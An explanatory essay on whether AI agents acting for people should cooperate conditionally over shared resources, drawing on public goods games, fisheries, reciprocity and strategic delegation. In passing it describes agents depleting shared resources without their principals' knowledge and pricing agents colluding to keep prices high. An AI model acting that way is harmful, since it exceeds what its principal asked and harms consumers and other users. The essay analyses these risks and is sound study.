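# Should AI agents that represent people be conditional cooperators?

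## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to other software, that plans and carries out tasks for someone. It may book appointments, buy goods, or write and run code. Agents that work for different people often use the same resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces its tests of language models with the example of an online service that accepts a limited number of requests per minute. Each agent can send requests as fast as is useful for its user's work, or it can hold back. If too many send at full speed, the service slows down for everyone. The agents don't know one another and can't communicate. They make decisions far too often for their users to approve each request, but a user can approve a policy, which is a general rule for how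 the agent will behave.

A shared battery poses the same problem, except that its users also fill it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) simulates an energy community in which each agent splits its daytime surplus between its own battery and a common reserve, and draws on the reserve when its own supply runs short. The grid covers any remaining shortfall. If each agent represented a tenant in the same building, every tenant would benefit from a full reserve but would gain a little more by leaving the others to fill it.

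### Principals, delegates and policies

The principal is the person an agent acts for, who bears the gains and losses. The delegate is the program that makes the choices. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts that researchers have studied such pairs for decades, mostly to find out how to keep the two aligned when their goals diverge and one knows more or risks more than the other. AI delegates add a gap between what the principal specifies and what the program does when it runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may run down a shared resource although its principal never asked for that and does not know about it.

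According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), a delegate exercises entitlements that the principal already holds and acquires none of its own. If that is right, a tenant gains no larger claim on the battery by switching on an agent.

In these settings, cooperating means contributing to the common resource or holding back from taking. Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing, and any cooperative policy has to be compared with it. A delegate that cooperates unconditionally contributes, or holds back, whatever the others do.

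A conditional cooperator contributes more when the others contribute more, which several rules could satisfy. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) count a player as perfectly conditional if they exactly match the average contribution of the others. Willis and colleagues describe a cruder rule, which is to cooperate in the first round and then whenever at least n other players cooperated in the previous round. In a group of four, this rule is very forgiving if n = 1, but if n = 3 the player stops cooperating after a single defection.

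Costly punishment means paying to reduce another player's earnings. Fehr and Gächter studied the effects of giving players this option in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). A delegate can combine punishment with either kind of cooperation. A punisher can target a particular player, whereas a delegate that stops contributing makes everyone poorer, including those who did their part. But the punisher has to know who did what, so an assistant on the anonymous service above, which at best sees how many others held back, could not choose a target.

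### The public goods game

Most of the evidence on these policies comes from one simple game. Each player in a public goods game receives an endowment and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally, no matter who paid. Each player's result is

earnings = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions

where m is what every player gets back for each token in the pot. Fischbacher and colleagues used groups of four, with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. A token in the pot is then worth 0.4 to the player who paid it and 1.6 to the four players together. The contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. The same conflict arises whenever m is below 1 and m times the number of players is above 1.

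If every player contributes either everything or nothing, one delegate's principal can earn the following.

| Other players who contribute 20 | Earnings if the delegate contributes 20 | Earnings if it contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Each player earns 32 tokens if all four contribute and 20 if nobody does. If only one free-rides, it earns 44 and the three contributors earn 24 each. A delegate earns 12 tokens more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so if it plays once and counts only its principal's tokens, it should free-ride. If all four delegates reason this way, their principals get 20 each instead of 32.

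With the numbers in the table, "enough" in the phrase "if enough others do" plausibly means at least two others. When three players contribute and one free-rides, the contributors earn 24 each, which is more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. When only two contribute, they earn 16 each and would be better off if nobody did. A stricter rule would be to stop contributing at the first free-rider. If all three contributors follow that rule, each earns 4 tokens less a round, unless stopping, or the prospect of it, persuades the free-rider to contribute. That can't happen in a single round, because everyone chooses at once. Conditional cooperation can therefore benefit the principal only if play is repeated or the others know the rule before they choose.

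Punishment has a similar structure. Suppose, for illustration, that each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. The contributors must then spend 4 tokens between them to take away the 12 that the lone free-rider gained by not contributing. The free-riding had already lowered the group's total from 128 tokens to 116, and the punishment lowers it to 100. Punishment therefore leaves the group worse off in a single round, but better off overall if it makes the free-rider contribute for at least two rounds. Each contributor would prefer that the other two pay for it. Cooperating but leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free-riding.

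Players of this game contribute to a shared pot, whereas a user of a rate-limited service is asked to hold back from using a shared resource. The incentives can be identical. If the pot starts with 80 tokens and each of the four players may withdraw up to 20, leaving a token in place has the same effect as contributing it. People still treat the two versions differently. *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) reports one-shot games of both kinds with 704 online participants in the United States. Contributions averaged 52% of the endowment when players had to provide the good and 39% when they had to maintain it. So even for human players, results from games about paying in may somewhat overstate restraint in using what is already there.

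### When the resource can run out

In both versions of that game, one player's enjoyment of the pot takes nothing from anyone else's, whereas in a fishery, what one person catches is gone for the rest. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) calls this property subtractability. It defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made resource that has a subtractable yield and is hard to exclude people from, and its examples include forests, irrigation systems and groundwater basins. *The Role of Rivalry* (Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud, 2006) treats this rivalry as the fundamental difference between a common-pool resource and a public good. In its experiment, people played one game of each type, with the same best outcome for the group but different equilibria (an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own). Play in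 both games began fairly close to the best outcome and quickly moved to that game's own equilibrium, so the participants did notice which game they were in.

In a fishery, each catch also affects how many fish there are to catch later, and this matters more for the choice of policy. In the version *Social Priors* (2026) uses, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills, so every agent gets at least 120 tons over twelve months. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is permanently empty and each agent gets only 20 tons in total.

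If one agent keeps to 10 tons while the other four take 20 each, 10 tons survive and grow to 20, and the four can take most of that the next month. The restrained agent has given up 10 tons of its principal's catch and saved almost nothing. Overfishing in response does not save the lake either. A player who withholds a contribution in the public goods game deprives each of the others of 8 tokens, but can contribute again in the next round with no lasting harm done. An agent that fishes harder because others overfished destroys breeding stock, hurts any agent that was still holding back, and may leave no fish with which to resume cooperation. Reid and colleagues warn of this spiral, in which each agent responds rationally to over-extraction by extracting more. They also expect restrained agents to lose out to greedier ones, and conclude that whoever governs the shared environment must enforce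 limits, for instance through quotas or prices. If a platform does that well, the delegate's own policy matters much less.

How dangerous retaliation is depends on how the resource refills. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a pool of service credits that resets every day. The agents exhaust it early, and work stalls for everyone, even those that used little. But the next day starts with a full pool regardless, so a delegate can respond sharply without shrinking later supply. The lake does not reset, and *Draining the Energy Commons* models a shared store whose capacity degrades.

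### When the group must reach a target

A collective-risk dilemma is a public goods game in which everyone is likely to lose what they hold unless total contributions reach a target. Its inventors had climate negotiations in mind, and researchers have since used it to compare people who choose for themselves with people who delegate the choice to a machine. In the version used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, an average of 20 per player. If the group misses it, there is a probability p that every player loses all their remaining units.

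Suppose p is 0.9. Players who each pay 20 keep 20 for certain, and players who all pay nothing keep 4 on average. If the others are each going to pay 20, a selfish player does best to pay 20 too, because paying nothing would make the group miss its target and leave that player with only 4 on average. In the public goods game, by contrast, free-riding earns the most whatever the others do. Huynh and colleagues prove that, for any risk short of certainty, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody contributes. In the other, the group hits the target exactly and no player pays more than p × 40, which is possible only if p is at least one half. Below that level of risk, players who care only about average earnings do better as a group by paying nothing. At p = 0.3, for example, they keep 28 on average. A delegate that contributed anyway, because it was generally disposed to cooperate,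 would make its principal poorer and help nobody.

The target also changes which conditional rules are sensible. Suppose that, at p = 0.9, one player will pay only 10 in total while the other five are each paying 20. The group will end 10 short, and each of the five will keep 2 units on average. If each of them pays 2 more, the group reaches the target and they each keep 18. This is unfair, since the player who paid 10 keeps 30, but a delegate that refuses to pay more than the others costs its principal an average of 16 units. However, players who can count on others to cover a shortfall have a reason to underpay, so a delegate known for covering shortfalls may end up paying more.

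### Three standards for "should"

One way to judge a policy is to compare what the person represented, the principal, earns under it with what that person would have earned under another policy among the same players. Comparing the principal's earnings with those of the other players is misleading. Huynh and colleagues show that in their game, unless catastrophe is certain, a player who contributes less than another expects to earn more than that player, whether or not the group succeeds. Free-riding therefore wins that comparison even when it leaves the principal with 4 units instead of 20. Game theory and simulation can give a policy's payoff against specified opponents. Experiments on people, on language models and on groups that mix people with programs provide evidence about which opponents a delegate will actually meet.

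Another standard is the group's welfare, which most of this literature measures as the sum of all players' earnings. In the four-player example that sum is 80 when nobody contributes, 116 with one free-rider and 128 with none. The sum doesn't reflect how earnings are divided. Higher contributions don't always increase it, since anything paid in above the target of a collective-risk game is wasted. The developer of a widely used assistant has particular reason to care about this standard, because a default setting affects how thousands of delegates behave at once, and many of them will meet each other. Experiments that report earnings after the cost of punishment provide evidence about group welfare, as do tests that fill a group with copies of one model.

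The third standard is whether everyone affected could accept the policy, including people outside the group. Sellers' pricing agents show why this standard has to be separate. If each agent keeps its price high for as long as its rivals do, and cuts it when they cut, the agents are successful conditional cooperators, because their principals earn more and so does the group of sellers. But their customers pay higher prices. Reid and colleagues note that such collusion typically benefits the organisations that deploy the agents and harms consumers and the integrity of the market. Outsiders can also be harmed without collusion. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises the possibility that agents of well-resourced users will regularly take the scarce appointment slots. Those agents might cooperate in sharing the slots among themselves, and a person who has no agent would still be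 unable to see a doctor.

Punishment raises a separate difficulty under this standard because the delegate spends its principal's money to make another principal poorer, and that person may not have chosen, or even known about, the behaviour being punished. Researchers can observe deployed software to learn who bears these costs and run experiments to learn what people tolerate, but whether people should have to tolerate it is an ethical question.

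## Theory of reciprocity in pairs and in groups

When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be in a player's interest because of how the others will react. Theorists first worked this out for two players, using the prisoner's dilemma, which resembles a two-player public goods game in which each player contributes everything or nothing. In the usual version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

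### Two players

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics to submit programs that would play this game against each other in matches of 200 rounds. The simplest of the 14 entries, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Their designers knew what had won the first tournament, but tit-for-tat won again.

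A player using tit-for-tat never finishes a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after the partner has. It won on total points because it and its partners earned a lot together, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. It would therefore have been a good delegate for a principal who wanted points, at least against the programs that academics submitted, but not for one who wanted to beat every counterpart.

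In a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. When two of them met, one kept cooperating while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. Southampton's programs took the top three places and many of the lowest. This strategy works if only the best score counts, but if each program had represented a different person, most of those people would have done badly so that a few could do well. A developer whose assistants serve many customers therefore can't judge a policy by its best results.

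The mathematics is easiest to see with grim trigger, a policy of cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for ever. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the current one. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

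δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

which means that the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Tit-for-tat is a milder threat and needs δ to be at least 2/3. Against it, a player can defect once, gaining 2 points, and then cooperate through a single round of retaliation, losing 3. That is unprofitable only if 3δ is at least 2.

The relevant δ is the chance of dealing with the same partner again. It is easily high enough for two households whose agents share a battery every night. It is too low for an agent buying a used sofa from a stranger, and unless others hear how the agent behaved, its principal gains nothing from a policy of reciprocating with that seller. Cooperation can also fail when the players know which round is the last. The entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody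 has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. People largely ignore this until the last few rounds. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain, and slight doubts can make cooperation sensible again.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) note in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* that repetition with conditional rewards and punishments can stabilise virtually any behaviour, including ruthless spite. Repetition can also stabilise high prices when sellers' pricing programs reciprocate. So the theory can identify policies that remain stable once they are common, but it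 can't predict which of them a delegate will meet.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose two tit-for-tat delegates, A and B, have cooperated for fifty rounds, and then a technical fault makes A defect. In the next round B retaliates, while A, which has seen only cooperation from B, cooperates. A then retaliates for B's retaliation, and B cooperates. They keep alternating, each averaging 2.5 points per round instead of 3, until another error either restores cooperation or makes both defect. If errors are random and the game is long enough, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so each player averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

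Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by cooperating after some of the partner's defections, chosen at random. How many can it afford to overlook? A partner who defects once gains 2 points. If the generous player forgives with probability q, retaliation comes with probability 1 − q and costs the partner 3. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3

so with these payoffs a delegate can forgive up to one defection in three. An accidental feud between two such delegates then lasts for two retaliations on average. A partner who always defects gets about 2.3 points a round, well short of the 3 available for cooperating. These figures are for long games, and a game that may end soon leaves less room for forgiveness. The philosopher Patrick Grim describes the 1992 work of Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in whose simulated populations the generous version, rather than the strict one,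 finally prevailed once there were random errors.

Another remedy is tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) cites evidence that this rule forgives far more under noise and still resists exploitation. But a partner who knows the rule can defect every second round and average 4 points, leaving the forgiving player's principal with 1.5. People can probe a widely used assistant until they discover its policy, which is a good reason to make forgiveness unpredictable.

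An assistant may also have hundreds of these relationships at once. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models players whose experience with one partner affects how they treat another. The more this happens, the less generous players can be and still resist a lone defector. As crosstalk increases, the most robust amount of forgiveness first rises and then falls. A delegate avoids the problem if it can tell its partners apart and keeps a separate record for each.

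### Why groups are harder

In a pair, a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected. In the four-player game, if a delegate stops contributing because of one free-rider, two-thirds of the loss to the others falls on players who had contributed. In a group of forty, nearly all of the loss would fall on contributors. Those players may not know why contributions fell, and may withhold in turn. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) says that group interactions "tend to blur the trails of those who defect".

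Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, analysed reciprocity in groups in 1988. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) restates their model. Players follow the threshold rule that Willis and colleagues describe, cooperating if at least k others cooperated in the previous round. If k = 0, they always cooperate. Players need to know how many others cooperated, but not which ones.

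Conditional cooperators may need even less information. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) describes a variant in which a player keeps cooperating if its own payoff in the last round was no worse than if nobody had cooperated. In the four-player game, this means cooperating only if at least two others did (k = 2), because a contributor joined by fewer than two others earns less than the 20 tokens it would have if nobody contributed. An agent on an anonymous service could follow such a rule just by measuring how well its own requests were served.

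Under the zero-tolerance rule (k = 3) in the four-player game, a player who contributes along with the others earns 32 tokens a round, while one who free-rides gets 44 once and 20 from then on. Contributing is at least as good as free-riding if δ ≥ 0.5, the same condition as for grim trigger in the two-player game. If the pot still multiplies contributions by 1.6, the required δ rises as the group grows but never exceeds 0.625.

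A more tolerant rule lets free-riders in. If everyone else uses k = 2, a single free-rider earns 44 tokens in every round while the other three earn 24. Boyd and Richerson therefore find that only the zero-tolerance rule can keep free-riders out of a population in which everyone uses the same rule. Yet tolerating the free-rider may be the best available response for each contributor's principal, though each would rather have been the free-rider. If any of the three contributors stopped, the other two would stop too. A contributor who defects would therefore earn 36 tokens once and then 20 a round, instead of 24 a round, so contributing is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.75.

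Much of the difficulty of reciprocity in large groups is getting it started. Suppose one delegate in ten is a conditional cooperator, the rest always defect, and groups form at random. In pairs, with the payoffs above, tit-for-tat earns more on average than always defecting if the game lasts at least seven rounds. In groups of four, a delegate using k = 3 benefits only if the other three use the same rule, which happens once in a thousand groups. Otherwise it loses 12 tokens in the first round and gets nothing in return. It needs 1,001 rounds to break even on average. In 1988 Boyd and Richerson concluded: "Reciprocity is likely to evolve only when reciprocating groups are quite small."

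Boyd and colleagues later studied whether living near relatives could solve this, because a conditional cooperator would then meet others like itself more often than by chance. With modest relatedness, a rule that required three cooperators in a group of ten could spread after a reasonable number of rounds. In groups of forty, a rule that required ten needed a very large number of rounds unless relatedness was high. Rules that required most of the group to cooperate were very unlikely to spread. The tolerant rules that did spread ended up as a minority among defectors. Boyd and colleagues concluded that punishing non-cooperators better explains widespread human cooperation.

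A developer can change the default for a large share of all software delegates overnight, so a cooperative policy doesn't have to spread from one in ten. If nine delegates in ten used the zero-tolerance rule, it would need only three rounds to beat defection in groups of four. But even then, if groups had forty members, only about one delegate in sixty would have no defectors in its group. A default therefore makes conditional cooperation much easier to start in small groups, but helps far less in a service with thousands of users.

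*The role of reciprocity* (2012), a post on a personal blog, disputes the model itself, arguing that people in large groups mostly deal with one another in pairs, and that overlapping pairs can spread cooperation through a whole company or country. That seems right about companies, but agents on an anonymous service lack such pairwise dealings. Reciprocity also takes hold more easily when players can contribute any amount instead of all or nothing. And in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, where players have fixed neighbours, very large groups sometimes favoured cooperation. The pessimistic result is strongest for strangers grouped at random.

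Mistakes also do more damage in groups. Choi and Huhh show that under the zero-tolerance rule, cooperation survives a round with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is each player's error rate and n is the group size. At an error rate of 1%, in a game with no fixed end, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds in a pair, 25 in a group of four and 3 in a group of forty. The review *Reciprocity* cites models in which an error rate of 2% makes reciprocity unlikely to evolve even among four players, and experiments in which people tracking ten partners misremember more than 20% of the time. AI agents should remember better than people, but they could still mistake a timeout for a defection.

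Errors can also protect cooperation. Without errors, tolerant and intolerant cooperators behave identically until a defector appears, so tolerant cooperators can become common enough for free-riders to exploit profitably. With errors, the different rules produce different payoffs, and Choi and Huhh prove that every conditional rule can then be stable if the game is likely enough to continue. Testing may have a similar problem, because a trial run in which every agent cooperates can't distinguish a delegate that will stand up to free-riding from one that won't.

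*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies another way to recover from mistakes, in which players cooperate after a round where everybody cooperated or nobody did, and otherwise defect. After one mistake, nobody contributes for a single round, and then everyone cooperates again. In the four-player game, however, a permanent free-rider would earn 44 and 20 in alternate rounds. That averages 32, the same as it would get by contributing, so a patient free-rider has no reason to stop.

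### Matching the average

Under a threshold rule, a delegate contributes either everything or nothing. A delegate could instead contribute all 20 tokens in the first round and, from then on, match the average of what the other three contributed in the previous round. If three of these matchers are grouped with one free-rider, each matcher sees first-round contributions of 20, 20 and 0, so it contributes 13.3 in the second round. The matchers' contributions keep falling by a third each round, to 8.9, 5.9 and 4.0 in rounds three, four and five. Contributions also tend to decline when people play the game in the laboratory.

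Over the whole decline, each matcher's principal earns 12 tokens more than if nobody had ever contributed, and the free-rider's principal earns 72 more. A free-rider gains only 24 against players with the zero-tolerance rule, because they respond much faster than matchers. A fourth player who also matches in a group with three matchers gains 12 tokens every round, so contributing overtakes free-riding after about six rounds, compared with two against the zero-tolerance rule.

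If an unconditional contributor, who puts in 20 tokens every round, replaces one of the three matchers, the other two matchers' contributions no longer fall to zero. Each settles at 10, the average of the other three players' contributions (20, 10 and 0). The pot then receives 40 tokens and returns 16 to each player. The unconditional contributor ends the round with 16, each matcher with 26 and the free-rider with 36. With different mixes of players, earnings per round settle as follows.

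| Group | Each unconditional contributor | Each matcher | Each free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matchers, 1 free-rider | – | 20 | 20 |
| 1 unconditional contributor, 2 matchers, 1 free-rider | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| 1 unconditional contributor, 1 matcher, 2 free-riders | 10.7 | 24 | 30.7 |
| 2 unconditional contributors, 1 matcher, 1 free-rider | 21.3 | 28 | 41.3 |
| 1 unconditional contributor, 3 matchers | 32 | 32 | – |

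The unconditional contributor in the second row adds 24 tokens a round to the group's earnings, compared with a group in which nobody contributes. Its own principal earns 4 tokens less than the 20 that matching would eventually have left. Most of the benefit goes to the free-rider, who gains 16 tokens, while the matchers gain 6 each. A person might knowingly accept this loss for the sake of the group, but someone whose assistant came with this setting would be subsidising strangers without having agreed to it.

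The incentives change too. Someone who joins three matchers earns 32 in the long run by contributing and 20 by free-riding. If one of the three is an unconditional contributor instead, free-riding earns 36, because contributions never fall to zero. One delegate that contributes unconditionally may be enough to make free-riding the better policy for another delegate's principal. Once there is a free-rider, a matcher who notices can raise its own earnings from 26 to 30.7 by free-riding as well.

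However, unconditional contributors do no harm when everyone else reciprocates, and they help the group recover from accidents. If four matchers are each contributing 20 and one accidentally contributes nothing for a single round, all four eventually settle at 15, because each keeps matching the average. Further accidents lower the level again. If one of the four contributes 20 whatever happens, the others climb back to 20.

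A rule between strict matching and unconditional contribution can have some of the advantages of both. Suppose each cooperative delegate contributes 5 tokens regardless of what others do, plus three-quarters of the others' average contribution. Four such delegates recover from mistakes. Three of them facing a free-rider settle at 10 tokens each and earn 22, compared with 20 for strict matchers. The free-rider earns 32, no more than it would by contributing. If the guaranteed part were any larger, free-riding would earn it more than contributing. This rule is the group version of forgiving one defection in three, and here too the safe amount would be different with another pot or more players.

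*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) generalizes the point about group size. In its version of matching, a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the previous round. Like the matchers in the table, this player earns exactly the group's average over a long game, whatever the others do. Matching therefore keeps a principal from earning less than the group's average, but it doesn't protect them from a low payoff if cooperation collapses, because the average is then 20.

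Hilbe and colleagues also define generous strategies, whose users accept more than their share of the loss when a group falls short of full cooperation. To keep free-riders from gaining, a generous player in a group of n must keep the others' average loss at or above a fraction 1 − 1/(n − 1) of its own. That fraction is two-thirds in a group of four and 97% in a group of forty, so a generous player in a large group can accept only slightly more loss than the others' average. In their simulations, generous players were the most common type in groups of fewer than six. With eight players, populations ended up either defecting or using extortionate strategies, which secure the user more than an equal share of any gains. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that large groups need something besides repetition, such as alliances, institutions or extra dealings between pairs.

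### Reputation

If delegates also dealt with each other in pairs, one could keep contributing to the shared battery but refuse a favour to a neighbour who never contributes. A fine also targets one neighbour, but imposing it costs the delegate money, while refusing a favour saves money. If delegates can learn how others have behaved, even those who weren't harmed can refuse. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, in which players help those with a good reputation and earn one by helping. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) finds that indirect reciprocity can coexist with direct reciprocity at intermediate group sizes.

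Whether refusing to help hurts a player's reputation depends on how observers judge the refusal. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad, so a player who refuses to help a known free-rider loses standing. Under stern judging, it is good to help someone with a good reputation and to refuse someone with a bad one, and the opposite choices are bad. This protects players whose refusals are justified, but observers have to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the player did.

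*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) models a population of 100 that mixes artificial agents with adaptive players who stand in for people. In each encounter, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the recipient 2. Reputations are public. The adaptive players tend to copy whoever earns more, while the artificial agents follow a fixed rule. Without artificial agents, most players defected. Four agents that helped only recipients in good standing were enough to raise cooperation considerably under image scoring, stern judging and a more lenient norm. Artificial agents that helped everyone were exploited and left the adaptive players' cooperation largely unchanged. A few that never helped destroyed the existing cooperation, even when helping was very valuable.

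This supports conditional over unconditional cooperation, as far as a model can. But the adaptive players are equations for imitating success, not people, and the artificial agents don't represent anyone. Pires and Santos measure how often players cooperate, so their results don't establish whether a person who sent a discriminating agent into such a population would gain from it or would mostly benefit the others.

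Public reputations are also a strong assumption. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), Pires and Santos let each player keep a private opinion of every other. Players come to disagree about one another, so a refusal that one considers justified looks selfish to another, who then refuses in turn. Cooperation was modest under image scoring, which doesn't depend on the recipient's reputation, and close to zero under every other norm they tested.

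They then added an artificial agent that helps only those it considers good. When the adaptive players met this agent often enough, cooperation became almost universal under all four norms. In one case, under the lenient norm and with a benefit three times the cost, most players ended up helping everyone and left it to the agent to refuse help to defectors. The agent can do this because it meets so many players, and because the model treats all artificial agents as one agent with one opinion. Competing assistants from several companies might disagree among themselves just as people do. If they did share one opinion, a mistake about a person would affect how every assistant treated them.

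Even with reliable records, players may not keep contributing to a shared pot. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) studies players who contribute only if everyone in their group has a good enough record. This can sustain contributions if each one is worth sufficiently more when others contribute too. If each contribution is worth less when others contribute, the only strict equilibrium is never to contribute. In the four-player game, a contribution returns 8 tokens to each player however many others contribute, so the positive result does not apply. When a group must reach a target, the condition can hold at some levels of contribution, because a payment can be worth far more when the others have nearly paid enough.

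Reciprocity that relies on records fails if agents are anonymous or can easily change their names. A delegate with a bad record could return under a new account, and the others would have to either trust newcomers, which rewards the trick, or shun them, which punishes honest ones. Duffy and Xie (2016) describe a way for strangers to cooperate without any records, which Michihiro Kandori analysed in 1992 for players who are randomly re-paired each round. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, so defection eventually spreads back to whoever started it. This can deter defection in some games, but it harms people who had nothing to do with the offence, and a single timeout could set it off.

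## Theory of delegates as binding commitments

Direct and indirect reciprocity both need later encounters, in which others can respond to what a player did. If a principal fixes a delegate's policy beforehand and lets the other players see it, they can respond to the policy before anyone acts. In theory, this can be enough for strangers who meet only once to cooperate, though it can also help one of them take a larger share.

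Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a buyer offers $16,000 for a house, and the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller has no reason to treat the offer as final. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller can only accept or refuse. According to Schelling, a principal can make such a commitment by giving an agent visible instructions that are hard to change, or by using an agent with incentives of its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its client, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

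The tactic fails if both sides use it. If the seller has also signed a binding promise not to go below $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have accepted a price between their two limits.

### Why a principal may want a delegate with other aims

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small example. Player 1 proposes one of two ways to split $6, either $5 for player 1 and $1 for player 2, or the reverse. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. A player 2 who decides in person will accept $1, so player 1 offers $1. Now suppose player 2 hires a delegate and pays it only if it refuses the low offer or accepts the high one. The delegate will refuse the $1 that player 2 would have accepted, so player 1, who can see the contract, offers $5. Player 2 gains as long as the delegate costs less than $4 in total.

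This works only if player 1 can see the contract. Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation, provided everyone knows that a contract could fully align the agent with the principal and that both value money and effort in the same way. Other players can't respond to instructions they can't see, so each principal does best with a delegate that pursues the principal's own interests. In a single round of the four-player public goods game, a secret instruction to contribute costs the principal 12 tokens and doesn't change anyone else's behaviour.

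Koçkesen and Ok find an exception. If player 1 sees that player 2 has hired a delegate but can't see the delegate's instructions, player 1 may reason that nobody would pay for a delegate that accepts $1, and so offer $5. But many people use an AI assistant just to save time, so using one reveals little about its instructions.

The contract also has to stay in force. Suppose player 1 makes the low offer anyway. Player 2 would then rather have the dollar, and could promise the delegate its usual fee for accepting. If player 1 expects this, the threat won't deter the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok exclude such renegotiation by assumption. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, allow principals to renegotiate in secret, and find that whether a public announcement still has an effect depends on the game. In the market that *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as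 Commitments to Cooperate* analyses, contracts keep their strategic value if the parties renegotiate them before the contracts become common knowledge. A principal can therefore revise an assistant's policy between rounds, as long as the others see the new version before they choose.

### Greedy and flexible delegates

In the 1980s John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, applied this idea to firms whose owners reward managers for something besides profit. A manager who is paid partly for sales produces more, and a rival who expects this produces less. The same arithmetic applies to two households drawing on a shared resource if each unit is worth 60 points minus the total number of units taken.

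| How the households choose | Units taken | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| One sends a greedy delegate | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
| Both send greedy delegates | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |
| Both hold back | 15 and 15 | 450 and 450 |

The greedy delegate in the second row acts as if each unit were worth 15 points more than it is. Its principal gains 50 points and the other household loses 175. If both principals can do this, in equilibrium each chooses a delegate that overvalues a unit by 12 points, and each ends up 112 points worse off than if both had made the decisions themselves. So if users of a shared resource can visibly set how hard their assistants push, this theory predicts they will make their assistants push too hard.

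The prediction changes if others respond in kind instead of backing down. Sklivas (1987) found that delegation makes firms that compete in quantities behave more competitively, while firms that compete in prices behave more like a cartel. In the public goods game, a selfish player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever others commit to, so it neither backs down nor responds in kind. A visible and irrevocable promise to contribute unconditionally therefore benefits that player without changing what it contributes.

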